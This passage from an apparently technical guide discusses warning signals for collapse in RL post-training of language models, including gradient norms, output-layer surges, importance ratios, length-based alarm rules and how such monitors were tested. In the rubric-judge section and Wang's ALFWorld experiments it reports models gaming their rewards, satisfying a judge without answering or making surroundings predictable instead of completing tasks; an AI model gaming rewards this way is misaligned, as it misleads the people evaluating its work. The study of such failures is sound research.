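$$\left\|\frac{g_1+g_2}{2}\right\|^2 = g_1\cdot g_2 + \frac{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}{4}$$

The first term estimates $\|g+b\|^2$, because the random errors in the two halves are independent and cancel on average. The second estimates $V$. If each half has a gradient norm of 0.5 and their dot product is 0.05, the squared norm of the full gradient is 0.15, of which 0.05 is common to both halves and 0.10 is random error. The ratio of the two terms is more useful than the norm because multiplying the loss by a constant does not change the ratio.

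The estimate needs no extra rollouts or backward passes, since training code usually processes a batch in pieces and adds up their gradients. The main overhead is memory for a second gradient, which at 32-bit precision takes 16 gigabytes for a model with 4 billion parameters and 32 gigabytes for one with 8 billion, spread over the GPUs. The code must also keep the two halves' gradients separate until it has combined each one across GPUs, which adds communication. Measuring only every tenth step, or only one layer, reduces the overhead.

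All rollouts for a prompt should go into the same half. GRPO compares their rewards with a shared average, so splitting a group would make the errors in the two halves depend on each other. A single measurement is erratic, and the dot product can be negative, so the two terms should each be averaged over perhaps 20 measurements before their ratio is calculated.

More seriously, the split cannot detect bias. Both halves use the same generation and training software, so a systematic error from a mismatch between the two programs appears in both halves and counts as signal. The ratio could look normal while the mismatch pushed the weights in a harmful direction. Comparing gradients computed on the same responses with and without an importance-ratio correction would give some indication of the bias.

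Zhang and colleagues inferred growing noise from the overall gradient norm. The other collapse studies below also report norms rather than split-batch estimates, so it is unclear how much warning a direct estimate of the noise would give.

### Gradient norms in runs that collapsed

In one run, the gradient norm rose well before training collapsed. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RLoop*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO's algorithm on about 17,000 mathematics problems as a baseline for their own method. The norm remained manageable for about 600 steps, then grew rapidly past 50, and training collapsed near step 750. An engineer monitoring the norm would have had at most 150 steps' notice, and less if the alarm threshold were high enough to ignore ordinary spikes.

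Accuracy on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set, peaked at around step 300 and then declined, although the training reward kept rising for more than 700 steps. The gradient norm started to explode before the collapse, but about 300 steps after the best checkpoint. Regular held-out evaluations would have given a reason to stop training much sooner.

It is unclear from this run whether length would have given an earlier or later warning, because Zeng and colleagues report reward, accuracy, entropy and gradient norm, but not response length. Their limit of 2,048 tokens would also have prevented a surge as large as the one in the Qwen3 runs.

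Their own method paused reinforcement learning every 200 steps, fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on correct responses to hard problems, and restarted from the result. Its gradient norm stayed below 0.3 over 800 steps. They suggest that the baseline's gradient norm exploded because the model had trained on the same problems about 45 times. That may be right for their run, but in the Qwen3 study, smaller datasets did not make the collapse happen sooner. Restarting also discarded the accumulated weight changes, and this could have prevented the explosion regardless of how often the problems repeated.

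Gradient explosions have also accompanied collapse in models that use tools. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes four GRPO runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns with tools. Each step used 1,024 responses and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, as in the Qwen3 length study. Some runs made one update per batch and others made four. In every run, the gradient norm suddenly exploded and the model collapsed, and the usual remedies did not help. Because even the runs with one update per batch failed, the researchers began to suspect training-inference mismatch.

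These failures are evidence that an exploding norm indicates real trouble, but they are weaker evidence that it gives useful warning, because a sudden explosion may leave little time to act. The researchers have since corrected some of their readings of the figures, so lead times taken from the original curves should be treated with caution. Because the researchers selected runs that had failed, this sample cannot show how often a norm explodes and then recovers.

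A gradient explosion can also come too late to serve as an early warning. In the search-tool run from *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, the gradient norm stayed stable until about step 120, although the probability of correct responses had been falling since step 60 and the reward had already begun to decline. Response length would have been no better as a warning, since in two 3-billion-parameter models from these experiments it stayed almost constant while entropy rose sharply before the collapse.

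The likely reason is that improbable tokens have larger log-probability gradients. As the model becomes less confident, its updates grow, which makes it less confident still. The average log-probability of correct responses changes early in this process, while the gradient norm changes late. Tracking that average also takes little extra compute, because the training software already computes the probabilities. It is uncertain whether it would give a similarly early warning in mathematics training without tools.

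### When the norm stays level or vanishes

A model can get much worse while its gradient norm looks normal. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write research answers, and a second model judged each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. In one experiment, the model being trained also wrote the rubrics for its next round of training. The researchers ran five rounds of this with Qwen3-30B-A3B to see when it would fail.

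| Round | Late average gradient norm | Average training reward | Score on research tasks | Share of extreme rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 0.249 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.19 | Could not be evaluated | 0.767 |

Between the third and fourth rounds, the score on held-out tasks fell by more than half, but the gradient norm hardly changed. The model had learned to satisfy the judge without answering the questions. Measures of gradient noise cannot detect this kind of failure, because the gradient still points towards higher reward after the reward has stopped measuring the right thing.

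The fifth round failed differently. At step 20, one oversized update moved the model far from its starting point. The gradient norm then dropped from about 0.15 to 0.003 and stayed there for the remaining 50 steps. All four responses to each prompt had become nearly identical, so every advantage was zero. The small gradient that remained probably came from the KL penalty, which was still pulling the model back towards the reference model.

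An alarm triggered only by a high gradient norm would have missed the lasting part of this failure. A very low norm can also mean that the model now solves nearly every training problem, so the engineer should also check the share of groups whose rewards are all equal and the reward in those groups. If most groups score full marks, the training set has become too easy, but if most fail or their text is nearly identical, the run has probably broken down.

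Mei and colleagues found an earlier warning in the share of rewards that were either 0 or at least 0.99. They recommend stopping training when this share exceeds both 0.15 and twice its value in the previous round. The rule would have stopped training at the third round, one round before the score collapsed. It does not apply to ordinary RLVR, because a right-or-wrong grader makes every reward extreme from the start.

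### A surge in the output layer

The overall gradient norm combines every layer's contribution, so a surge in one layer may be hard to see. In *When to Stop Reusing*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at layers separately to find out why training often fails when the optimiser reuses rollouts. Generating rollouts can take more than 80 per cent of GPU time, so making several updates with each batch would save a lot of compute. In their experiments, four updates per batch sped up learning at first, but performance later degraded severely.

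Every 10 steps, the researchers measured how much each type of layer had changed. When performance began to degrade, the change in the output layer rose sharply, while the attention and feed-forward layers remained stable. The output layer is the last weight matrix, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. The researchers saw this pattern in six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tested two of the models on mathematics, household tasks in a text game, online shopping and question answering with a search engine, and the other four on mathematics only. Without reuse, the output layer changed smoothly throughout training.

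The gradient of the output layer for a single token has a simple form:

$$\|G_i\| = |\rho_i A_i|\;\|e_i-\pi_i\|\;\|h_i\|$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the importance ratio, $A_i$ is the advantage, and $h_i$ is the internal state that enters the output layer. The vector $\pi_i$ contains the model's probabilities for all possible tokens, and $e_i$ has a 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other. A token that had a very low probability when it was sampled can reach a huge ratio after a few updates. GRPO's clipping does not limit the effect of a huge ratio when the advantage is negative, because the objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, and the unclipped one is more negative. At a ratio of 50, the token contributes 50 times as much to the gradient as it would at a ratio of 1.

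In other layers, the error signal first has to pass back through the rest of the network, which can weaken it. Miao and colleagues prove that the squared gradient norm of any one intermediate weight matrix, divided by that of the output layer, is at most:

$$\frac{C}{(1-p_i)^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the sampled token, and $C$ depends on the model. Across ten models with up to 235 billion parameters, the median value of $C$ was below 0.1. For a token with a probability of 0.01, an intermediate matrix would then have at most about a third of the output layer's gradient norm. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit is a hundred times $C$, which is too loose to be useful. A model can also have more than 200 such matrices, so their combined gradient may exceed that of the output layer. This could explain why the overall norm did not show a clear spike.

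A second bound connects the output layer's gradient to how far the model has moved since it generated the rollouts:

$$\hat\chi^2 \ge \frac{\|G\|^2}{c_{\max}} - 1, \qquad \hat\chi^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i^2 - 1$$

$G$ is the output layer's gradient averaged over the $N$ tokens in the batch. The constant $c_{\max}$ is the largest squared gradient that any single token would have if its importance ratio were 1. If $\|G\|^2$ were five times $c_{\max}$, the divergence $\hat\chi^2$ would have to be at least 4.

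The bound is probably too loose to prove that a surge signals a dangerous change in the model, although Miao and colleagues regard it as proof. The gradients of hundreds of thousands of tokens mostly cancel when averaged, so $\|G\|^2$ is normally a tiny fraction of $c_{\max}$. It could grow a thousandfold and still leave the right-hand side negative, in which case the bound implies nothing. The gradient can also grow because advantages are larger or tokens less probable, without any change in the ratios. The case for the signal therefore depends more on the experiments than on this theorem.

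### How Dynamic Gradient Gating uses the surge

Their method, Dynamic Gradient Gating, checks the output layer's gradient before each update. Let $q_t=\|G_t\|^2$ be its squared norm at update $t$, and let $\Delta q_t$ be the change since the previous update. The test compares this change with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the preceding 20 changes:

$$z_t = \frac{\Delta q_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

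If the recent changes had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02, an increase of 0.03 would give $z_t=1.5$. When $z_t$ exceeds a threshold, the method discards the gradient, stops reusing the batch and generates new rollouts. It does this before the gradient reaches the Adam optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients and would otherwise carry its effects into later updates. The method always applies the first update on each batch.

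The thresholds are 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0, which are very low for an alarm. If the changes followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.5 would discard about 31 per cent of the updates it checked even when nothing was wrong. This is acceptable here because a false alarm wastes only one update and the unused part of a batch, but an alarm that pauses a whole run would need a much higher threshold. The test detects sudden jumps and adapts to steady growth, so it could miss a norm that climbs slowly over 100 steps.

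The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with up to four updates per batch. On all four kinds of task, it avoided the collapse that occurred with unrestricted reuse. It matched the final performance of training without reuse using about a third to a half as many rollouts, and training took 24 to 53 per cent less time. Results on mathematics were consistent across three random seeds.

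These experiments provide stronger evidence than most studies of warning signals, because the researchers acted on the signal and the collapse disappeared. But the method also reuses each batch less. With a 31 per cent chance of stopping before each repeated update, it would average about 2.5 updates per batch instead of four. It outperformed fixed schedules of one, two, three and four updates, which suggests the timing of the stops matters. Stopping at random equally often would have been a stricter comparison.

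Another experiment compared possible signals on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but did not include response length. The output layer's gradient norm spiked as the collapse began, while the KL divergence, the share of clipped tokens and the overall gradient norm showed no distinct spike. With a lead time of roughly zero, the spike came early enough to block a bad update, but too late to plan a change to the run.

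It is also unclear whether the signal works when each batch is used for only one update, as in the Qwen3 length study. The ratio between new and old probabilities is then exactly 1 for every token, so the mechanism that Miao and colleagues describe is absent. Mismatch might still produce a surge in the output layer, but they did not test this. In models that use the same matrix for input and output tokens, as many small ones do, the logged norm also includes gradients from the input side.

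### Extreme importance ratios that averages miss

A few tokens with extreme importance ratios can affect an update strongly while barely changing the averages on a dashboard. Suppose one token in 1,000 has a ratio of 30 and the rest have ratios of 0.97. The average ratio is 1.00, and even the 95th percentile of $|\log\rho|$ is only 0.03. The effective sample size shows the problem more clearly. Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a page of documentation for a training library, defines it for importance weights $w$ as:

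$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w/\mathbb{E}[w]\right)^2\right]}$$

This equals 1 when all weights are the same and falls as a few weights dominate more. In the example it is 0.54, so the batch is about as informative as an equally weighted one slightly more than half its size. The library can log this and other mismatch measures for monitoring without applying any correction to the training.

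Effective sample size depends on response length if each weight is the ratio for a whole response. The effective sample size would fall from 0.90 to 0.70 as responses grew from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, assuming the per-token divergence of 0.0001 used earlier to illustrate Li and Liu's variance formula. Calculating it from per-token ratios avoids this effect.

For models that use tools, the average over all tokens can obscure where instability begins. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small experiment that tracked the 95th percentile of $|\log\rho|$ separately for text-only contexts and for contexts that followed a tool's output. The percentile stayed level or fell in text-only contexts but grew steadily after tool calls, while loss, reward, entropy and average KL divergence remained stable.

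The proposed explanation is that tools return text the model would rarely have written, and the reference model gives low probabilities to many of the tokens that follow. Small changes in the model then produce large ratios, and more of the updates come from such contexts as training goes on. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth, which supports this explanation.

However, the experiment doesn't show how long before failure the tail begins to grow, because Microsoft doesn't report the step at which either happened. It presents the result as a qualitative pattern from short runs. The formula behind the explanation also divides by the reference model's probability, whereas the variance of an importance-weighted update depends on the model that generated the rollouts, which may be a much more recent version. The tail could therefore grow relative to an old reference only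 because the model has learned something new.

It still seems sound for an engineer training a model with tools to measure ratios separately before and after tool calls, using the weights that generated the rollouts as the baseline. A higher percentile, such as the 99.9th, or the effective sample size would detect tails that the 95th percentile misses.

### Comparing the warning signals

No study has compared response length, truncation rate, overall gradient norm, output-layer norm and mismatch on the same set of stable and collapsing runs. Miao and colleagues compared four signals but left out length. Zhang and colleagues recorded length, the gradient norm and mismatch together, but published the order and timing of the changes for only one model. The lead times in the table come from different models, tasks and definitions of collapse, so they can't be used to rank the signals.

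Response length has the longest published lead time, and the truncation rate takes equally little compute to track, but both react to many harmless changes. The gradient norm is worth logging in every run because the clipping code already computes it, although it can change late or not at all when a run fails. Mismatch has the best evidence as a cause of collapse, but that evidence doesn't show that it gives early warning.

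| Signal | Lead time in published runs | Extra cost | What else moves it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length | About 190 steps in one Qwen3-4B run; no warning in the search-tool runs | None | Prompt difficulty, token limit, loss and reward | Weak: one dated case, and responses also lengthened in stable runs |
| Truncation rate | Not measured; it passed 10% as Khatri and colleagues' baseline failed | None | Token limit, forced interruptions, masking of truncated responses | Moderate as a correlation across several large runs; no test as a forecast |
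| Overall gradient norm | Up to 150 steps in RLoop's baseline; too late in a search-tool run | None if the code already clips gradients | Length, choice of loss, accuracy, batch size | Moderate that explosions accompany collapse; weak on timing and false alarms |
| Output-layer gradient norm | Roughly zero | Very small | Rare tokens, size of advantages, shared input and output weights | Good for runs that reuse rollouts; untested elsewhere |
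| Average mismatch | Roughly zero in the Qwen3-4B run; four steps late in the *LEGO-RL* run | Up to one extra forward pass per batch | Number format, model's certainty, length if summed over tokens | Strong as a cause of collapse; weak as an early warning |
| Tail of importance ratios | Not measured | Small once the ratios are available | Tool outputs, stale rollouts, choice of reference model | Weak: one small qualitative experiment |

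## Setting a warning rule and testing it on past runs

After a run has failed, it is easy to find a curve that moved before the collapse. A warning rule has to detect that movement while the run is still going, without also being triggered by the many movements that are not followed by a collapse. The rule therefore has to specify in advance how large a change must be, what to compare it with and how long it must last.

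### Turning a length curve into a rule

A rule for response length needs four settings. A smoothing window averages out the differences between batches, and a baseline provides the earlier length for comparison. A threshold ratio sets how far length must rise above the baseline, and a persistence requirement sets how many steps the rise must last. With $L_t$ for the average response length at step $t$, the following ratio compares the last 10 steps with the 50 before them:

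$$q_t = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(L_{t-9},\dots,L_t)}{\mathrm{mean}(L_{t-59},\dots,L_{t-10})}$$

The alarm goes off once $q_t$ has stayed above 2 for five steps in a row. A second alarm for $q_t$ staying below one half for five steps would cover abrupt shortening. These numbers are a plausible starting point, but nobody has shown they are the best.

A test of the rule on the Qwen3-4B run has to use the published description instead of the logged data. Suppose response length stays at 1,000 tokens until step 105, rises by 250 tokens per step to 3,500 at step 115, and then levels off.

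| Step | Length | Recent average | Baseline | $q_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 110 | 2,250 | 1,375 | 1,000 | 1.38 |
| 114 | 3,250 | 2,125 | 1,000 | 2.13 |
| 118 | 3,500 | 2,975 | 1,030 | 2.89 |
| 134 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 1,725 | 2.03 |
| 135 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 1,775 | 1.97 |

The ratio first exceeds 2 at step 114, and the alarm goes off at step 118, 182 steps before the collapse at about step 300. Smoothing and persistence delay the alarm only slightly here, because the raw length passes 2,000 tokens just eight steps before it.

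Only part of that lead time is usable. Zhang and colleagues prevented the collapse when they first cut the learning rate at step 204, but not when they first cut it at step 250. An engineer warned at step 118 would therefore have had at least 86 steps, but fewer than 132, to make the first cut. The idea of watching for a surge came from this run, so this result isn't a test of the rule.

The last two rows of the table show a side effect of a moving baseline. The longer responses gradually enter the baseline, so by step 135 the ratio is back below 2 even though length has not fallen. The software therefore has to record the alarm when it goes off and keep showing it. A persistence requirement of more than 21 steps would have missed this surge.

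A moving baseline also ignores slow growth. If length doubles every 100 steps, $q_t$ stays at about 1.2. A fixed baseline, such as the average over the first 50 steps, would catch that growth, but it would also have kept the alarm on for most of Ring-Zero's successful first stage. The moving baseline suits a warning about surges better, but it prevents the rule from going off before step 64. The Qwen3-8B run with a length penalty was already losing accuracy by step 40, so a run at risk of failing that early needs a shorter baseline. The baseline should restart after a change of token limit or training data.

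In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) define a gradient-norm criterion with a baseline, a threshold ratio and a persistence requirement, but no smoothing window. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and fixed the criterion in advance. A run failed when its accuracy dropped below half its best so far. If that never happened, it failed at the first rollout batch whose gradient norm exceeded four times its early median, provided that at least three of the next eight batches also exceeded that threshold. Using the median keeps one early spike from distorting the baseline. As a live alarm, this criterion would go off three to eight batches after the first batch over the threshold, or 24 to 64 weight updates in their usual set-up.

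Their results also suggest counting responses rather than weight updates when comparing runs with different batch sizes. Without clipping of the importance ratios, runs with 4,096 responses per batch failed after 56 to 80 weight updates, while a run with 512 failed after 648. Runs of both sizes failed after roughly 30,000 to 50,000 responses. The learning rate was proportional to the square root of the batch size, so these counts may not be similar under other schedules. The 182 steps in the Qwen3-4B run come to about 186,000 responses.

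### Fixing the settings in advance

Three possible windows, three baselines, four ratios and three persistence requirements make 108 rules. An engineer who tries them all on 20 old runs will probably find one that separates the failures from the successes by luck. The engineer should choose the settings using one group of runs, write them down before looking at a second group, and then score the rule on that second group.

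The engineer can choose the threshold by deciding how many false alarms are tolerable. For each healthy run in the first group, the engineer records the highest value that $q_t$ stayed at or above for five steps in a row. With 14 healthy runs, a threshold just below the third-highest of these values would produce three false alarms, or about one for every five healthy runs. If that threshold is 4, surges are common in healthy runs of this kind, and a threshold of 2 would be of little use.

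Some decisions about scoring also have to come first:

- An alarm counts only if it comes before the onset of collapse. One that goes off later has detected the failure but not predicted it.
- A warning needs an expiry date, such as 300 steps. Otherwise, a surge at step 100 would get credit for a collapse at step 3,000.
- A run that ended soon after an alarm, or in which someone intervened, belongs in a separate group, because its outcome is unknown.
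- The label for failure must not use the signal under test. A gradient-norm alarm would look too good if a high gradient norm were part of the definition of failure, as it is for some runs in *Two Clocks*.

Studies of other kinds of failure show that an alarm can detect a failure without giving early warning of it. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tests alarms on single responses that degenerate as the model writes them. A rule based on the token cap caught every such response from two models but gave early warning of none. An alarm on the truncation rate could have the same weakness during training if responses start hitting the limit only once the model is failing. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), the median lead time before harmful behaviour passed 6 per cent was zero steps on held-out fine-tuning runs.

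### False alarms and missed collapses

Suppose a team tests the length rule on 20 past runs, 6 of which collapsed. The rule gives a warning before the collapse in 5 of those 6, but also in 7 of the 14 healthy runs. The team then tries a stricter rule that also requires a second signal, such as a rise in the gradient norm.

| Rule | Warnings in 6 collapsed runs | Warnings in 14 healthy runs | Warnings that were right | Collapses missed |
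|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 5 | 7 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Length and second signal | 4 | 1 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

Reporting only that the length rule caught five of the six collapses would overstate its value, because 42 per cent of the runs it flagged collapsed, compared with 30 per cent of all runs. Adding the second signal makes a warning much more informative, but the rule then misses a third of the collapses.

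Runs without a warning collapsed at about the same rate under both rules, 1 of 8 under the length rule and 2 of 15 under the combined rule (both 13 per cent). The length rule catches one more collapse but raises six more false alarms, so it is the better rule if missing one collapse is worse than six false alarms. That is likely if the response to an alarm is to save a checkpoint and read some rollouts, but unlikely if the response is to stop the run.

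Twenty runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 28 to 99 per cent for 4 correct warnings out of 5, and 15 to 72 per cent for 5 out of 12. These intervals overlap so much that the team can't be sure the second signal helped. Runs that share a model, a dataset and most settings also provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

### Monitors tested on 300 runs

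Larger tests give little reason to expect a simple rule to do well. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 failed training runs with 200 healthy ones from the same sources. The runs covered pretraining and fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. The failures included reward collapses, lasting jumps in the loss and blow-ups in KL divergence. Each monitor checked a run at up to four points and could raise one alarm. The researchers set each monitor's threshold on runs from other sources, aiming for one false alarm per five healthy runs.

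The table gives lead time and compute as shares of a run's planned budget. The compute columns assume that an alarm stops the run.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Median lead time | Saved per failed run | Lost per healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike in the loss | 17% | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reading the log and settings | 36% | 9% | 7% | 15% |
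| Boosted trees (a classifier trained on curve statistics) | 41% | 60% | 20% | 17% |

At a rate of one false alarm per five healthy runs, random alarms would catch about a fifth of the failures, so the loss-spike rule did about as well as chance. Even the best monitor missed more than half of the failures. Stopping every run it flagged would have saved the equivalent of 20 full runs among the failures and thrown away 34 among the healthy runs. On these figures, automatic stopping would save more training than it wasted only if more than about 46 per cent of runs were going to fail.

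A threshold on KL divergence caught 51 per cent, but Zhao and colleagues left it out of the ranking because they had used a KL criterion to label 38 of the failures.

In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues measured how often their best numerical detector ranked a failing run above a healthy one, where chance would give 50 per cent. For reward collapses, this fell from 81 per cent near the failure to 53 per cent at the longest lead times. They did not test a rule based on response length. Such a rule might do better on RLVR runs than these monitors did on their mixed set, but anyone who claims that it does should have to show it under similar conditions.

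### A frozen rule tested on new collapses

Wang (2026) ran a small test of this kind in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3 models as agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Besides the reward for completing a task, an agent received a small reward for getting better at predicting what it would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, this small reward dominated GRPO's update, as a small length bonus can. The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable. They ended up repeating the same actions, predicting the results perfectly and completing almost no tasks.

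Wang's warning rule has three conditions:

- entropy has declined;
- prediction accuracy has reached at least 0.95;
- average episode length has reached at least 95 per cent of the maximum.

The rule uses the run's history because the three signs appear one after another. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, froze the rule, and evaluated it once on 14 other runs. Three of these had collapsed, and the rule had raised an alarm 73, 53 and 13 steps before the collapse. It also raised an alarm on one of the 11 healthy runs. In a later, larger evaluation, the agent from that run completed 38.6 per cent of tasks, against an average of 44.1 per cent for the ordinary baseline. The run may have had a real problem, but it did not collapse, so counting the alarm as false is the cautious choice.

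The procedure is worth copying, but it was tested on few runs. Three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29 per cent, and one false alarm in 11 healthy runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 41 per cent. Two of the healthy runs had also helped to motivate the combined rule, so only nine were independent. Wang discloses this, and also that one completed run was missing from the test and that five later collapses were never scored. Scoring those five would be an easy way to strengthen the result.

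The held-out runs that collapsed were also similar to the ones used to set the thresholds. They had the same kind of agent, game and prediction reward, and differed mainly in group size or in the weight of that reward. The test therefore shows that the rule detects new cases of one kind of failure. It does not cover two 8-billion-parameter runs that collapsed in a different way, after Wang trained the model directly on the correct predictions instead of rewarding it for making them. Wang measured response length in only one of these runs, where it fell from 179 tokens per step to 36.

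Length in this rule means the number of actions in an episode, up to a maximum of 50, rather than the length of a response. Episodes are shorter when the agent completes its task early. If failed episodes take all 50 actions and successful ones take 20, an average of 47.5 means that about 8 per cent of episodes succeed, close to the 6.5 per cent that Wang uses to date the collapse. The length condition is therefore partly another measure of failure. Its nearest equivalent in mathematics training is the truncation rate, and the prediction condition has no equivalent there. The result offers almost no support for average response length as a warning signal.

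A warning 13 steps ahead may also have come too late to be useful. In Wang's original 4-billion-parameter run, validation success began to decline steadily about 40 steps before it reached zero. If the run with the 13-step warning followed a similar course, its validation success was already declining when the warning came. In these experiments, the changes that prevented collapse all took effect before the decline, and later changes failed.

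### A dashboard that puts entropy first

Some practitioners would start with a signal other than length. In the handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends five main panels for a training dashboard and calls entropy the most predictive.

| Panel | Warning sign | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | A steady slide from about 0.4 | Below 0.10 for about 10 steps |
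| Reward and its standard deviation | Standard deviation falls towards zero | None given |
| KL divergence from the reference model | A sudden spike | About 0.5 |
| Gradient norm | Spikes | Cap at 1.0 |
| Format errors | A growing share of outputs that software cannot parse | None given |

According to Verma, most failed runs show trouble on these panels 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Verma presents the limits as starting points and advises readers to set their own before a run. The advice comes from experience with runs on one or a few GPUs, many of them training agents that use tools. The book doesn't report how often the same signs appeared in healthy runs, so the 30 to 100 steps describe only runs already known to have failed. The cap on the gradient norm also serves more to limit the update than to raise an alarm, since a healthy run may reach it often.

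Wang's experiments provide some of the missing examples of false alarms. Entropy dipped to 0.095 in a run that was doing well and to 0.094 in one that underperformed without collapsing. In a third run it reached 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28 to 59 per cent. If those dips lasted ten steps, Verma's limit would have flagged all three runs. An engineer who checks only the current entropy can also miss a collapse, because entropy rebounded to between 0.39 and 0.52 after Wang's agents had collapsed.

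An entropy alarm needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied GRPO's clipping thresholds and found that performance deteriorated both when entropy fell close to zero and when it kept growing. Both limits should come from healthy runs of the same model and task.

Elsewhere in his book, Verma treats length as a sign of wasted tokens when the median response gets longer while accuracy stays level, typically between steps 100 and 200. He recommends changing how the loss averages over tokens. He also lists length among the first things to check when entropy collapses and then explodes. In both cases, length helps explain a problem more than predict one.

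Verma and Zhang et al. may both be right about their own runs. The failures in Verma's catalogue often begin with a model that has stopped exploring, which entropy measures directly, whereas the Qwen3 base models' response lengths changed greatly long before the models failed. Entropy is therefore a natural candidate to combine with length in a warning rule. An engineer could score three rules on the same past runs: a length surge alone, entropy outside its usual range alone, and both within 50 steps of each other. If the combined rule catches no more collapses than entropy alone and raises as many false alarms, length adds nothing to the warning.

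## Responding to a warning

When a length alarm goes off, the engineer should save a checkpoint, including the optimiser's state, and read a few dozen rollouts before changing any settings. Lowering the learning rate slows whatever the model is learning but doesn't remove the incentive to learn it. If responses are growing because the grader accepts text after the answer, a slower run will produce the same long responses a few hundred steps later. There is usually time to read the rollouts first, since an alarm in the Qwen3-4B run would have left at least 86 steps to act.

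### Faults in the stopping rule and the reward

A stricter stopping rule can end length growth without any change to the optimiser, as it did in Ring-Zero, where Tang and colleagues kept the rule in every stage. An engineer can test such a correction by regrading the last few batches of stored rollouts and counting how many responses change from correct to wrong. If hardly any do, the fault it targets is too rare to explain the growth. Regrading takes almost no compute because it needs no new generation.

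A grader that accepts repetition loops is the most urgent fault, because Cheng and colleagues' run collapsed within five updates of the first rewarded loops. It is safer to pause a run with this fault while inspecting it. After the fault is corrected, training should restart from a checkpoint saved before response length began to grow, since the later weights already make the unwanted text more likely.

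If the samples contain useful new reasoning and accuracy is rising on a fixed set of prompts, the best response may be to leave the settings alone and evaluate more often. Changing the optimisation is appropriate when the text and the reward look sound but either held-out accuracy stalls or mismatch per token starts to climb. Returning to an earlier checkpoint alone will probably not help, because it did not prevent collapse in the mixture-of-experts runs in *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*.

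### The length-triggered learning-rate schedule

Zhang and colleagues respond to a length surge by lowering the learning rate in stages. The rate halves every $T$ steps until it reaches a tenth of its starting value, and the step of the surge determines $T$:

$$\eta_t = \max\left(\eta_0\, 2^{-\lfloor t/T \rfloor},\ 0.1\,\eta_0\right), \qquad T \approx 1.8\, t_{\text{surge}}$$

Here $\eta_0$ is the starting rate, $t$ is the training step, and $\lfloor t/T \rfloor$ is the number of complete periods so far. The 4B model's surge came near step 110, which gives a period of 198. The experimenters used 204, the number of steps in one pass through the data. The 8B model's surge came near step 90, which gives a period of 162, and they used 160.

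| Learning rate | 4B model, from step | 8B model, from step |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 204 | 160 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 408 | 320 |
| 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 612 | 480 |
| 10⁻⁷ (the floor) | 816 | 640 |

With these schedules, both models reached a higher peak in validation accuracy than with a constant rate, and the gradient norm and the mismatch stayed low. Zhang and colleagues also tried two other periods for each model:

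| Model | Period | Period divided by surge step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 125 | 1.14 | Stable |
| 4B | 204 | 1.85 | Stable, and slightly better than 125 |
| 4B | 250 | 2.27 | Collapsed, but later than with a constant rate |
| 8B | 100 | 1.11 | Not much worse than 160 |
| 8B | 160 | 1.78 | Best |
| 8B | 204 | 2.27 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 declined |

The period is measured from the start of training, so a later surge means a longer wait before the first cut. That wait is $0.8\,t_{\text{surge}}$ steps, which was about 90 steps for the 4B model but would be 400 for a surge at step 500. The 4B run collapsed only about 190 steps after its surge. If that gap does not widen when the surge comes later, the first cut would come too late for any surge after about step 240. Cutting soon after the alarm is safer, and the trials suggest that it does little harm, since a first cut 15 steps after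 the 4B model's surge also kept training stable.

Learning slows after each cut to the learning rate, and the BF16 number format may slow it further. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) describe how small updates get lost in rounding. The optimiser stores the weights at 32-bit precision, but generation and training use copies rounded to 16 bits. For a weight of typical size in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the BF16 copy changes only once the stored value has changed by about 6 × 10⁻⁵. That takes around 60 updates in the same direction at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and around 600 at 10⁻⁷. After the first four updates at the higher rate, 98.8 per cent of the BF16 weights still had their original values.

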